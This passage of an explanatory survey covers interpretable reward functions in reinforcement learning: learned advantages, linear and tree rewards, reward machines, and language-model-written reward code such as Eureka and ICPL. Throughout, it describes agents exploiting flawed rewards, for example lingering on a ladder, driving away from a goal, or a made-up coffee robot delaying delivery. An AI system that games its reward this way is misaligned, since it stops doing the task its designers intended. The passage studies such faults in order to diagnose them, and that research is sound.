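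Errors in the learned advantage can do more damage. If all the clips have the same length, the labels carry no information about a constant added to every step. The best action should have an advantage of 0, so if every number is 0.1 too high, the agent can earn 0.1 per step for as long as it avoids finishing. If every number is 0.1 too low, it has a reason to finish early, even when the task should continue. Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned function with choosing the action that it scored highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. In 73 of those, they could predict which approach would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the ideal policy finished the task.

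Adding clips that continue after the task ends, with no further reward, brought the best action's score closer to 0. These experiments used synthetic labels generated from regret, so they show what follows if people judge by regret, and the researchers accept that not everyone always does.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Maximising the score of each response separately is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good response now may lead to a worse conversation later. If the score is an advantage, it already takes the rest of the conversation into account. A high score would then mean that a response is close to the best available at that point, not that the conversation is going well.

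### When labels confuse means with ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Marklund and colleagues point out that she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that treats the choice as evidence of enjoyment will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

Preference labels can cause the same confusion. People comparing two clips may consider what is likely to happen after each one ends. If the learning method assumes that they count only the reward inside the clip, it credits the expected future reward to the states in the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for one-step clips that begin in the same state, the learned reward can simply equal the value of each state plus a constant. More generally they consider a mixture, up to scale and an added constant:

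learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value of the state

where β is above 0 and at most 1. This resembles shaping without the subtraction. The agent receives a state's value on every visit and never pays it back, like the bonus of 4 for each arrival at B.

Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In a version of the researchers' example, an agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, which it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Staying there then yields 1 per step, while the full cycle yields only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state,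 where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed β has this effect in their example if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The danger arises when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can return to a useful intermediate state as often as it likes. They proved their theorems about bad outcomes only for the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to match the formula exactly. But they point to similar behaviour in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The agent received learned reward for being at the top of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely.

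A reader who finds a high reward for an intermediate state can check whether it is a real incentive or only shaping by adding up the rewards around a loop. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds nothing to that total, so if the agent earns reward at every step for standing on a ladder, the incentive to stay there is real. The test requires knowing which loops the agent can follow, which depends on the environment and can't be learned from the reward function alone.

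## Rewards as weighted features and decision trees

The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurements of the situation such as a temperature or a distance:

R(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The care home's heating reward has this linear form. One feature equals 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and has a weight of 1. The other equals 1 when the heater is on and has a weight of −0.6. The weights set the trade-off between comfort and heating, so a reader can see that a step of heating is justified if it adds at least 0.6 of a comfortable step.

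Linear rewards remain common in robotics. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) fits a linear reward alongside a neural network. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) assumes a linear reward because its method for choosing what to ask people depends on that assumption. The true rewards in its tests may still be nonlinear.

### What the weights leave out

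Readers can't compare two weights until they know the units. A reward that subtracts 1 for each degree Fahrenheit away from the target is the same objective as one that subtracts 1.8 for each degree Celsius, though the second looks almost twice as strict.

Correlated features also make weights hard to interpret. Suppose a room has two thermometers that always agree, and people prefer the room warmer. Weights of 1 and 0 fit their choices, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Someone who reads the last pair might wrongly conclude that people want the second thermometer to read low. An agent with those weights would, however, gain reward by chilling a bedroom if a carer moved the second thermometer there.

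*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method that makes this ambiguity explicit by keeping the whole region of weights that agree with people's answers and shrinking it with each new comparison. A reader who saw the full region would know that the labels barely constrain the weight on either thermometer alone. The method also builds artificial trajectories for people to compare, which could in principle separate features that always occur together in ordinary data.

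A linear reward can't make one feature matter only when another is present. In CartPole, a cart slides along a track to balance a pole hinged on top. The true reward is 1 when the cart is within the permitted stretch of track and the pole is nearly upright, and 0 otherwise. With one yes-or-no feature for each condition, no weights reproduce this rule. The reward must be 0 when only one condition holds, so each weight must be 0, but then the reward is also 0 when both conditions hold.

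A developer can solve this by adding a third feature that is 1 when both conditions hold. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* generally recommends keeping the sum linear and putting the complications into the features. The reader then has to understand the features too, and there may be many of them, since thirty features make 435 possible pairs.

An additive model learns a curve for each feature instead of a single weight. A curve for temperature could rise to a peak at 70°F and then fall, and a reader could see this on a graph. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto et al., 2026), which concerns ordinary prediction and not rewards, describes a version with a small neural network for each curve. An additive model still can't express that two conditions must both hold unless it has a surface for each pair of features, and the number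 of parameters then grows with the square of the number of features.

The developer may also have left out a feature that people care about. Katz, Maleki and colleagues addressed this in a driving task by learning one extra feature from the comparisons (*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, 2021). The extra feature improved predictions of people's choices, but it was a neural network, so part of the reward became unreadable again and the researchers had to analyse that part separately.

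### How to learn a reward tree

A decision tree can require two conditions by testing them in sequence, first whether the cart is in place and then, if it is, whether the pole is upright. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a method for learning such trees from preferences, which Bewley and colleagues later revised. Each test compares one feature with a threshold. The return of a trajectory is found by multiplying the number of steps it spends in each leaf by that leaf's reward and adding up the results, so the tree is a linear reward whose features are the leaves.

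Learning starts with whole trajectories. The program looks only at which trajectories people preferred and finds a number for each one, its estimated return, such that the Bradley-Terry model predicts the choices as well as possible. At this stage it makes no use of what happened within a trajectory. (The 2022 version used an older statistical model of choice, which Bewley and colleagues found made little difference.)

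The next step spreads these returns over the leaves. The program divides each trajectory's estimated return G equally among its T steps, then gives each leaf the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

reward of leaf = Σ (G/T × steps the trajectory spends in the leaf) / total steps in the leaf

where the sum runs over the trajectories. Take two trajectories of ten steps, a good one with an estimated return of 10 and a bad one with an estimated return of 0. Each step of the good one has a share of 1, and each step of the bad one has a share of 0.

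| | Steps in leaf P | Steps in leaf Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good trajectory (return 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Bad trajectory (return 0) | 2 | 8 |
| Reward of leaf | (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.8 | (2 × 1 + 8 × 0)/10 = 0.2 |

Under this tree the good trajectory earns 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 and the bad one earns 3.2. The order is right, although the gap has shrunk from 10 to 3.6.

Rewards of about 1.33 for P and −0.33 for Q match the returns exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting the leaves by regression in this way and found the results brittle. A region could receive an extreme reward if only a very good or very bad trajectory had visited it, perhaps for a single step. Averaging is steadier, and it lets the program calculate each leaf's reward separately, so splitting one leaf doesn't change the others.

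The disadvantage of averaging is causal confusion. Suppose leaf P means "the lights are on" and leaf Q means "the lights are off". People preferred the first trajectory because the room was warm, but the lights happened to be on for eight of its ten steps. The formula still gives 0.8 for having the lights on, because every step of a good trajectory gets the same credit whether or not it helped. Only trajectories in which the room is warm with the lights off, or cold with the lights on, would correct the mistake. Averaging also gives more weight to whatever lasts longer, so a hundred steps spent stuck against a wall count a hundred times, while the one bad turn that led there counts once.

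The leaves aren't given in advance, so the program grows the tree from a single leaf, in which every step earns the same reward. In the example that reward is 0.5, both trajectories earn 5, and the program counts the tie as a mispredicted preference. Splitting the leaf into P and Q corrects the error. At each stage, the revised method tries every feature and every candidate threshold and keeps the split that removes the most mispredicted preferences. The original method chose splits that made the shares within each leaf as similar as possible, which is faster to compute but less directly related to people's choices.

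Both methods choose one split at a time, without looking ahead. They then remove splits one by one until a single leaf remains, and keep the tree from this sequence that best balances errors against number of leaves. Smaller trees are easier to read, and Bewley and colleagues cite Tien and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are more prone to causal confusion. When new labels arrive during training, the revised method regrows the tree from scratch, because building on the existing tree had locked in poor early rules.

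### Four tasks and 62 participants

Bewley and Lecue tested the original method on four simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright, landing a spacecraft, crossing a small maze to reach food while avoiding lava (FoodLava), and driving a car around obstacles to a goal (RoboCar). Each task used 600 to 620 preference labels, about an hour of human work. To get trajectories for comparison, they first trained an agent on each task's true reward and recorded its attempts from start to finish.

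When the labels were calculated from the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched the first agent on the pendulum and RoboCar and did slightly worse on the other two tasks. In a survey, 62 people then each judged ten pairs of trajectories for every task. These participants had no access to the true reward. Their labels produced good agents for the pendulum and the spacecraft, but the agents for FoodLava and RoboCar failed.

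In FoodLava, the tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third of the maze, because the averaging included many recorded trajectories that got that far and most of them went on to the food. The trained agent crossed most of the maze but then had no incentive to continue to the food.

Letting people judge the agent while it learns can help, because they can mark down bad habits as they appear. The two researchers tested this on two tasks, with one of them as the only participant. In the first spacecraft run, they stopped changing the reward after 100 attempts. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In the second run, they spread the same number of labels over 190 attempts. The new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, in the simulator's units, and the agent landed softly. A reader could see the fault in the first tree, which had no rule about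 speed near the ground.

Trees can also recover a simple objective quite precisely. In one FoodLava run with synthetic labels, the food region began at 8 in both directions, and the highest-reward leaf began at a horizontal position of 7.95 and a vertical position of 8.06.

### The diagnosis of RoboCar

RoboCar is the most detailed example of someone finding a fault by reading a tree. The trained car sometimes reached its goal but at other times drove straight ahead and ignored it. The learned tree contained these rules:

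| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Within 1.16 of the goal | Highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | Smaller but positive |
| Farther away, and outside a narrow corridor around the starting line | Negative |
| Farther away, in the corridor, facing away from the goal | Positive |
| Farther away, in the corridor, facing the goal | Negative |

The first two rules make sense. Bewley and Lecue traced the third to the way each attempt began. The car always started facing right, while the goal's position varied, so the goal was easiest to reach when it lay to the right. Most successful trajectories therefore ran straight along the corridor, and the tree penalised leaving it.

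The last two rules fit the data, although they look absurd. Successful cars often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many steps, still facing it. Averaging over time therefore made facing the goal look bad. A better tree would have penalised contact with obstacles, which was one of the available features. The researchers don't know why the method failed to use it, but they suggest that participants may have marked down collisions inconsistently.

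They also used the tree to follow the fault through training. By episode 50 of 1,000, the agent had learned to avoid the regions with negative rewards, and after that it explored less. Its visits to the goal peaked at around episode 700 and then declined. Episodes 950 and 975 both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, so both would have looked successful on a graph of total reward, but the car approached the goal in only one of them and drove forwards with the goal behind it in the other.

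This is good evidence that a tree can explain a failure, but weaker evidence that reading a tree prevents failures. Bewley and Lecue had built the RoboCar environment, knew its true reward and had already watched the agent go wrong. I think most people would question a reward for facing away from the goal, but fewer would question the corridor, which might look like a sensible rule about staying in lane.

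To correct the fault once a reader has recognised it, the researchers recommend using more balanced data or collecting labels during training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead has people give a reason with each choice. A participant who wrote "it got stuck on the block" would supply the information that the RoboCar labels lacked.

### Trees and neural networks in simulated flight

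Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks with a simulated jet to find out how much performance trees lose. In Follow, the jet turns and flies in formation with another aircraft. In Chase, it stays above a safe altitude while pursuing an aircraft that moves erratically. In Land, it approaches a runway. Each method learned from 1,000 synthetic labels on 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

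They measured performance by a regret ratio. A score of 0 means that the agent does as well as one trained on the true reward, and 1 means that it does no better than random behaviour. Negative scores are possible because a learned reward sometimes guides training better than the true one. The median results were as follows:

| Task | Neural network | Revised tree | Tree with the original splitting rule |
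|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The neural network performed best every time, but the revised tree came fairly close with only about 20 leaves. The revised splitting rule also outperformed the original on all three tasks. In plots of the flights, the best revised tree for Follow was almost indistinguishable from the neural network.

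Oddly, trees did worst on the task with the simplest true reward. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for Follow as

R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

where "up error" is the angle between the upward directions of the two aircraft. A person can read this at a glance as three weights, but a tree has to approximate a smooth slope with a staircase. Between one threshold and the next, the agent gets no reward for coming closer. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees fall less far behind as the true reward becomes more complicated and less linear. They call for further experiments, since three tasks can't establish a trend. If they are right, developers should choose a readable form to suit the objective: weights for steady trade-offs and trees for thresholds.

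The revised trees predicted the labels for Follow and Land better than the neural networks did, but still produced worse agents. As in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on comparisons was a poor measure of reward quality.

One Chase tree, with 17 leaves, shows what a reader might get from this method. The true reward has four terms:

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

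The tree had the altitude limit exactly right, and its agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the ideal distance of 20 was missing. The tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so its distance rules did nothing to discourage the jet from flying dangerously close. The tree's regret ratio was still negative, meaning its agent outperformed one trained on the true reward. A pilot could notice the missing distance rule by reading the tree, but not by looking at the score.

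The tree also contained rules about features that played no part in the true reward. Some of these may have been useful guidance, such as a penalty for falling farther behind. Another leaf gave an undeserved reward to a jet more than 73 units away. Bewley and colleagues traced it to a single step in the eighth best of the 200 trajectories, which was credited because the trajectory as a whole had done well. They could also use the data to justify a correct rule, the penalty for flying too low. Its leaf contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In all 49 direct comparisons between those trajectories and ones that visited the neighbouring leaf, the one that had stayed higher was labelled as better.

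Performance held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong, and the neural network's lead usually narrowed as labels became scarcer or less reliable. However, all the labels came from formulas, and the 2023 paper leaves tests with real pilots to future work. That paper presents the same experiments to an aviation audience, so it is not an independent replication. It also reports that engineers with aerospace experience helped choose the 30 features. The trees are readable largely because experts had already turned the raw flight data into named quantities.

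### Trees that train like neural networks

Kalra and Brown wanted to avoid hand-chosen features, especially for tasks in which the agent sees only images. They used differentiable decision trees, which developers can train by gradient descent in the same way as neural networks. An ordinary test sends a state left or right. A differentiable test gives a probability of each:

p(left) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(w · x + b))]

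Here x is the input, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharply the probability changes. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree's soft reward is an average over the leaves, weighted by these probabilities, while its hard reward comes from only the most likely leaf.

A thermostat's reward tree might have one test, whether the room is above 68°F, with a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. With β = 1, the soft rewards at 65, 67, 69 and 71°F are 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, while the hard rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Raising β to 5 makes the soft rewards at 67 and 69°F about 0.01 and 0.99, almost the same as the hard rewards.

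Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the soft rewards and adjusts every test and leaf at once, instead of working in separate stages as Bewley's method does. The disadvantage is that each test may combine all the inputs in a weighted sum, which Bewley and colleagues (2023) argue is much harder to read than a threshold on one feature when there are many inputs.

Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. In one, the developer lists the allowed rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. In the other, the developer sets only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a value between them. They compared the two kinds in grids where each square's reward was the handwritten digit shown on it. The figures are percentages of the best possible return.

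| Digits | Listed rewards, soft or hard | Range, soft | Range, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 71.7 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

The leaves with listed rewards did badly because, in the smaller grid, their most probable values were always 0 or 3. The range leaves performed close to the neural network. In the smaller grid, Kalra and Brown could see how the tree sorted the digits, for instance by using the vertical stroke of a 1 to tell it from a 2. The larger tree for ten digits was much harder to follow.

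### The missing track limit in CartPole

The CartPole experiment shows how a tree can reveal an omission. Kalra and Brown generated 200-step trajectories from random behaviour and labelled them with the true reward, which requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. Under random behaviour, the pole usually falls long before the cart nears its limit, so the labels contained plenty of information about the pole but very little about the track.

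The learned tree had three tests and four leaves. Since it used only two inputs, the researchers could plot each test as a map of cart position against pole angle. The maps showed a preference for small angles but no clear boundary at 2.4 units. To check whether this mattered, they trained agents on the reward from two starting positions, one near the centre and one at the track limit. The maximum score is 200.

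| Starting position | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the track limit | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The tree appeared perfect from the centre, but at the limit it was nearly useless, and so was the neural network. The tree did not make the reward more accurate, but it let the researchers see the fault before they had trained an agent.

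Kalra and Brown describe their trees as "a kind of alignment debugger tool". But in CartPole, the people debugging had written the labelling rule and expected the data to be biased, so they knew to look for a boundary at 2.4. Someone who had never thought about the end of the track would have seen a clear preference for upright poles and might well have approved it.

### Rewards that train well and rewards that read well

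Hard rewards are easier to read but can be harder to learn from. In the thermostat example, an agent that warms the room from 65 to 67°F receives the same hard reward as before, while the soft reward rises from 0.05 to 0.27 and signals progress.

The hard reward did not reduce performance in CartPole, but it reduced performance in the digit grids by three to four percentage points. Kalra and Brown then tried two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, in which each input is a stack of four video frames. Some leaves were unreachable, so they also trained versions with a penalty that pushed each test to send about half the inputs each way. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to reduce the effect of a few lucky runs.

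| Game | Soft | Hard | Soft, with penalty | Hard, with penalty | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

The neural network did much better than any of the trees. The soft reward beat the hard one in three of four comparisons, which fits Kalra and Brown's hypothesis that hard rewards give the agent too little guidance in complex games. But the evidence is noisy. By the ordinary mean, the soft reward won only two of the four comparisons, and the best Breakout tree outscored the neural network by 83.5 to 58.3, with a standard deviation of 130.9.

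The Atari trees were also harder to read, because each test was a small image-processing network that nobody could interpret directly. Kalra and Brown instead sorted game images by how likely the test was to send them down the left branch, then compared the images at the two extremes. This comes close to a post hoc explanation of each test, and it depends on the viewer guessing correctly what the images have in common.

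They still found faults this way. The Breakout tree rewarded images with many missing bricks, while the true reward comes from hitting a brick. An agent trained on the tree therefore earns reward at every step for bricks it broke long ago, much like potential-based shaping without subtracting the previous state's potential. The agent's behaviour still looked reasonable because it had to break bricks to increase the number missing.

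In Beam Rider, the tree did not reward destroying enemy ships, and agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network's reward did the same. The researchers had seen the problem in the tree before training, but they found no way to diagnose the neural network's reward in advance.

Trees have therefore worked best where someone had already supplied a few meaningful measurements, as in CartPole and the flight tasks. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the reward as code, so its tests aren't limited to thresholds on a fixed list of features.

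## Rewards as programs and automata

A reward tree uses only information from the current step. It can reward a robot for entering an office, but it can't make that reward depend on whether the robot collected coffee earlier unless the developer supplies a feature that records this. Finite-state machines and ordinary code can keep such records and still be readable to people.

### Reward machines

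A *reward machine* is a reward function written as a few states with arrows between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a simple reward machine by its states, including a starting state and any final states, and by two rules. Given the current state and the named events that have just occurred, one rule determines the next state and the other determines the reward. A separate *labelling function* detects which events have occurred in the environment.

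In their main example, a robot in an office building must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine has two working states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office, no decoration broken | End | 1 |
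| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and earns nothing.

The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee and 0 for reaching it without coffee. If the environment's state is just the robot's location, a reward function that depends only on the current state cannot express this, because it assigns the office one fixed value. The machine makes the reward depend on both the location and the machine state. The agent receives both, so it can learn to head for the coffee in one machine state and for the office in the other.

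A reward machine has finite memory, so it can handle a task with three cups by adding a few states, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Developers can also write tasks for reward machines in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, and then translate them, though people often find these statements hard to check.

Training can exploit the machine's structure. When the robot enters the office without coffee, the learning program can also calculate what the same step would have earned with coffee, and learn from that too. Another of Toro Icarte and colleagues' methods trains a separate skill for each arrow, but it can produce worse behaviour than the machine specifies. The coffee-fetching skill is trained with a bonus for reaching coffee, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee station even when a different one would make the whole trip shorter. Inspecting the machine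 would not reveal this problem, because the bonus is not part of it.

### Learning a machine from data

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns the reward machine while the agent trains. Whenever the current machine predicts the wrong rewards for a run, the method stores that run and finds the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored run. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee and earns 0, then later enters with coffee and earns 1. A one-state machine can't reproduce both results, so the method adds a state. The revisions must end because each mismatch rules out a candidate, and there are only finitely many candidates no larger than the true machine.

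A small machine is easy to read, but it may omit anything that never appeared in the data. If the robot has never stepped on a decoration, the smallest machine doesn't need a rule about decorations, just as the CartPole tree had no clear track limit.

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) addresses tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Its method collects runs of random behaviour and searches for a machine whose states narrow down which events can come next. It searches again when new experience suggests the machine is wrong.

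Other methods need no observed rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine from optimal behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use neither rewards nor event labels. They determine which trajectories contain enough information, let the program request extensions of them, and demonstrate the method in small grid worlds. Without event labels, a person reading the machine would presumably have to work out what each arrow stands for.

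*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents a method that learns an automaton by asking which of two event sequences is better and whether a proposed complete automaton is correct. A person answering the second question would have to spot any error in the whole automaton, so the method assumes the skill that readable rewards are supposed to use.

### Events and their detectors

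The word "coffee" on an arrow means whatever the labelling function detects. In the office example, the event occurs when the robot reaches the coffee's location. If the coffee machine there were empty, the robot could still earn its reward by going to the office without coffee. The error would be in the labelling function, which the diagram doesn't show.

Language models can now write both a reward machine and its detectors. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines from task descriptions, along with Python code for the detectors and a plain-language description of each state. A second model criticised the drafts, and a person could approve or correct them. Agents trained with these machines solved three long puzzle tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress. The researchers describe the machines as interpretable and easy to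 modify, but this is their own impression, which they did not test with readers. A person can at least check the detectors, since they are code.

That option disappears when the detector is a neural network. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which interprets images, to decide which events have occurred. Because the model makes mistakes, their program assigns a probability to each machine state and gives the agent the change in expected total reward. Suppose the program estimates a 30% chance that the robot has coffee, and the robot then enters the office. If that event is equally likely with or without coffee and the detector recognises it reliably, the robot receives a reward of about 0.3, a number that appears nowhere in the machine. The method achieved higher success rates than other rewards based on vision-language models in all three test domains,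 but people who read only the machine would not know exactly what the agent was optimising. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning the machine itself when the event labels are unreliable.

### Eureka

Code is a more flexible form than a reward machine, and language models can write it quickly. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on GPT-4. It works in a loop:

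1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Each must return a total and a list of its named terms.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores it with a fitness function, a measure of success that people have already written.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with a table of how each term and the success score changed during training.
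4. It writes 16 revised candidates, and the loop repeats for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task.

The instructions include rules of thumb for using the table. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. Without the term-by-term statistics, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' designers. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, although their detailed results suggest that this figure includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, after they capped extreme scores. Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

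These results show that a language model can find a reward that trains agents well when developers already have a measure of success. The fitness function supplied that measure, so Eureka was not discovering what people wanted.

### Using comments and preferences

For behaviour that is hard to score, Ma and colleagues replaced the statistics with a person's comments. A simulated humanoid was supposed to run, but it first moved by squat jumps, then waddled with its body low, then hopped on one foot. The person described each problem, and GPT-4 revised the code. A large majority of the 20 students surveyed preferred the final gait to the original Eureka agent's, although the final gait was slightly slower.

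Three of the four comments described the robot's movement. The last was about the code, because the person had read the reward and noticed that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso.

GPT-4 put the penalty back, but in the printed code the penalty replaces the reward calculated so far with −1 instead of subtracting from it. If the other terms add up to less than −1, crouching raises the reward. That could easily happen, since another line counts the airborne feet of all the robots simulated in parallel and penalizes every robot for the total. None of the four comments mentions either problem.

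In *ICPL* (in-context preference learning), Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) use preferences instead. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and a person picks the best and worst videos of the agents. The model then receives the code behind those two videos, statistics, and a history of earlier winners, and writes six more. Picking the best and worst takes nine comparisons per round, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

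On all nine tasks, ICPL with synthetic choices matched or beat conventional preference methods that used 15,000 comparisons. But so did a version in which the language model wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback and the researchers picked the best result by its true score. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the language model's prior knowledge and its access to the environment's code.

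Teaching a humanoid to jump like a person was a better test of the preferences, because the task has no obvious reward formula. A volunteer rejected an early agent that got off the ground by lifting one leg and chose one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. The final agent bent both legs and jumped, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred it to the best agent produced without feedback. The participants judged videos, so the study did not test whether people can read the code.

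### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have reduced the computation the loop needs and extended it to new kinds of data. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which revises code without training a policy in every round; PROF, which works from previously recorded data; and a method that writes rewards from video demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues use evolutionary search to infer reward code from expert behaviour, and their program builds a library of functions it can reuse across tasks.

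Methods for checking generated reward code have advanced less. The pipeline in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, but code can pass those tests and still reward the wrong behavior.

*medR* (2026) found that reward code written by several language models for clinical tasks gave consistently worse results than the paper's own, more structured method. A sepsis reward written by GPT-5 scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that the agent pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

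### How readable the code is

Ma and colleagues compare two rewards for pushing a block with two robot hands. The human-written one is full of abandoned lines, while they call Eureka's "clean and interpretable". Eureka's reward is shorter, but it uses only the block's position, so a block facing the wrong way can earn just as much as one facing the right way. The human-written reward accounts for the block's orientation by measuring the distance from each of its handles to that handle's own target.

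Some generated code is longer. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that producing a reward for a whole task at once tends to become highly complex, and its method divides the task into simpler stages.

The relative importance of terms can also be hard to see. One Eureka reward for running adds a velocity term and a posture term without weights, so the two look equally important. By the end of training, the velocity term was about 204 and the posture term about 3.3, because an exponential function made the velocity term grow rapidly as the robot sped up. The statistics made this imbalance obvious, and GPT-4 rescaled both terms.

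A term's name may even be the opposite of its effect. To a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 added an "angular velocity penalty" that was meant to discourage fast spinning. Above a speed of 5, the code subtracts

exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and almost nothing at 6. An object spinning just above the limit can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by spinning faster. Ma and colleagues present the change as an example of targeted improvement, and the success score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The loop selects code by its score, so a term can remain in the code without doing what its name suggests.

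### A flawed reward program

Even when every name is accurate, the terms can combine badly. Here is a made-up reward for a robot that carries coffee to a desk:

```python
def reward(robot):
    near   = 1 / (1 + robot.metres_to_desk)    # get close to the desk
    steady = 0.5 if robot.cup_is_level else 0  # don't spill
    done   = 20 if robot.cup_on_desk else 0    # deliver; the run then ends
    return near + steady + done
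```

The robot starts four metres from the desk, moves one metre per step and needs one more step to put the cup down. A run lasts at most 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. If the robot delivers the coffee without waiting, it earns 0.75, 0.83, 1 and 1.5 on the four steps to the desk and 21.5 for putting the cup down, or about 25.6 in total. It also earns 1.5 for each step it stands at the desk with the cup level. If it waits there until step 100 to put the cup down, it earns about 168.1, so the best policy under this reward is to delay delivery until the last step.

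Raising the delivery bonus doesn't help. With a bonus of 200, prompt delivery earns 205.6 and late delivery earns 348.1. The gap is still 142.5, because the robot collects the bonus either way and gains 1.5 for each of the 95 steps it waits.

Eureka's statistics might not reveal the fault either. The closeness and steadiness terms would both be near their maximum, and a fitness function that counted deliveries would give a perfect score. The best clue would be run length, which Eureka also reports.

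A better version would add 1 for each metre of progress and subtract 1 for each metre of retreat, 0.5 whenever the cup tilts and 0.1 for every step. With the original bonus of 20, prompt delivery would then score 23.5 and late delivery 14.

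## Splitting rewards and values into named parts

Naming the terms of a reward shows what an agent earns at each step, but the agent chooses its actions based on the reward it expects in the future. The coffee robot in the last section earns 1 per step for being at the desk and 0.5 for keeping the cup level, and neither number looks like a reason to withhold the coffee. In *reward decomposition*, the developer keeps the reward terms separate during training, and the agent learns a separate value for each one, which estimates how much future reward will come from that term.

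### From split rewards to split values

The reward is a sum of named parts:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

where c stands for a part, such as closeness or delivery. For any fixed policy π, the value splits in the same way:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a)

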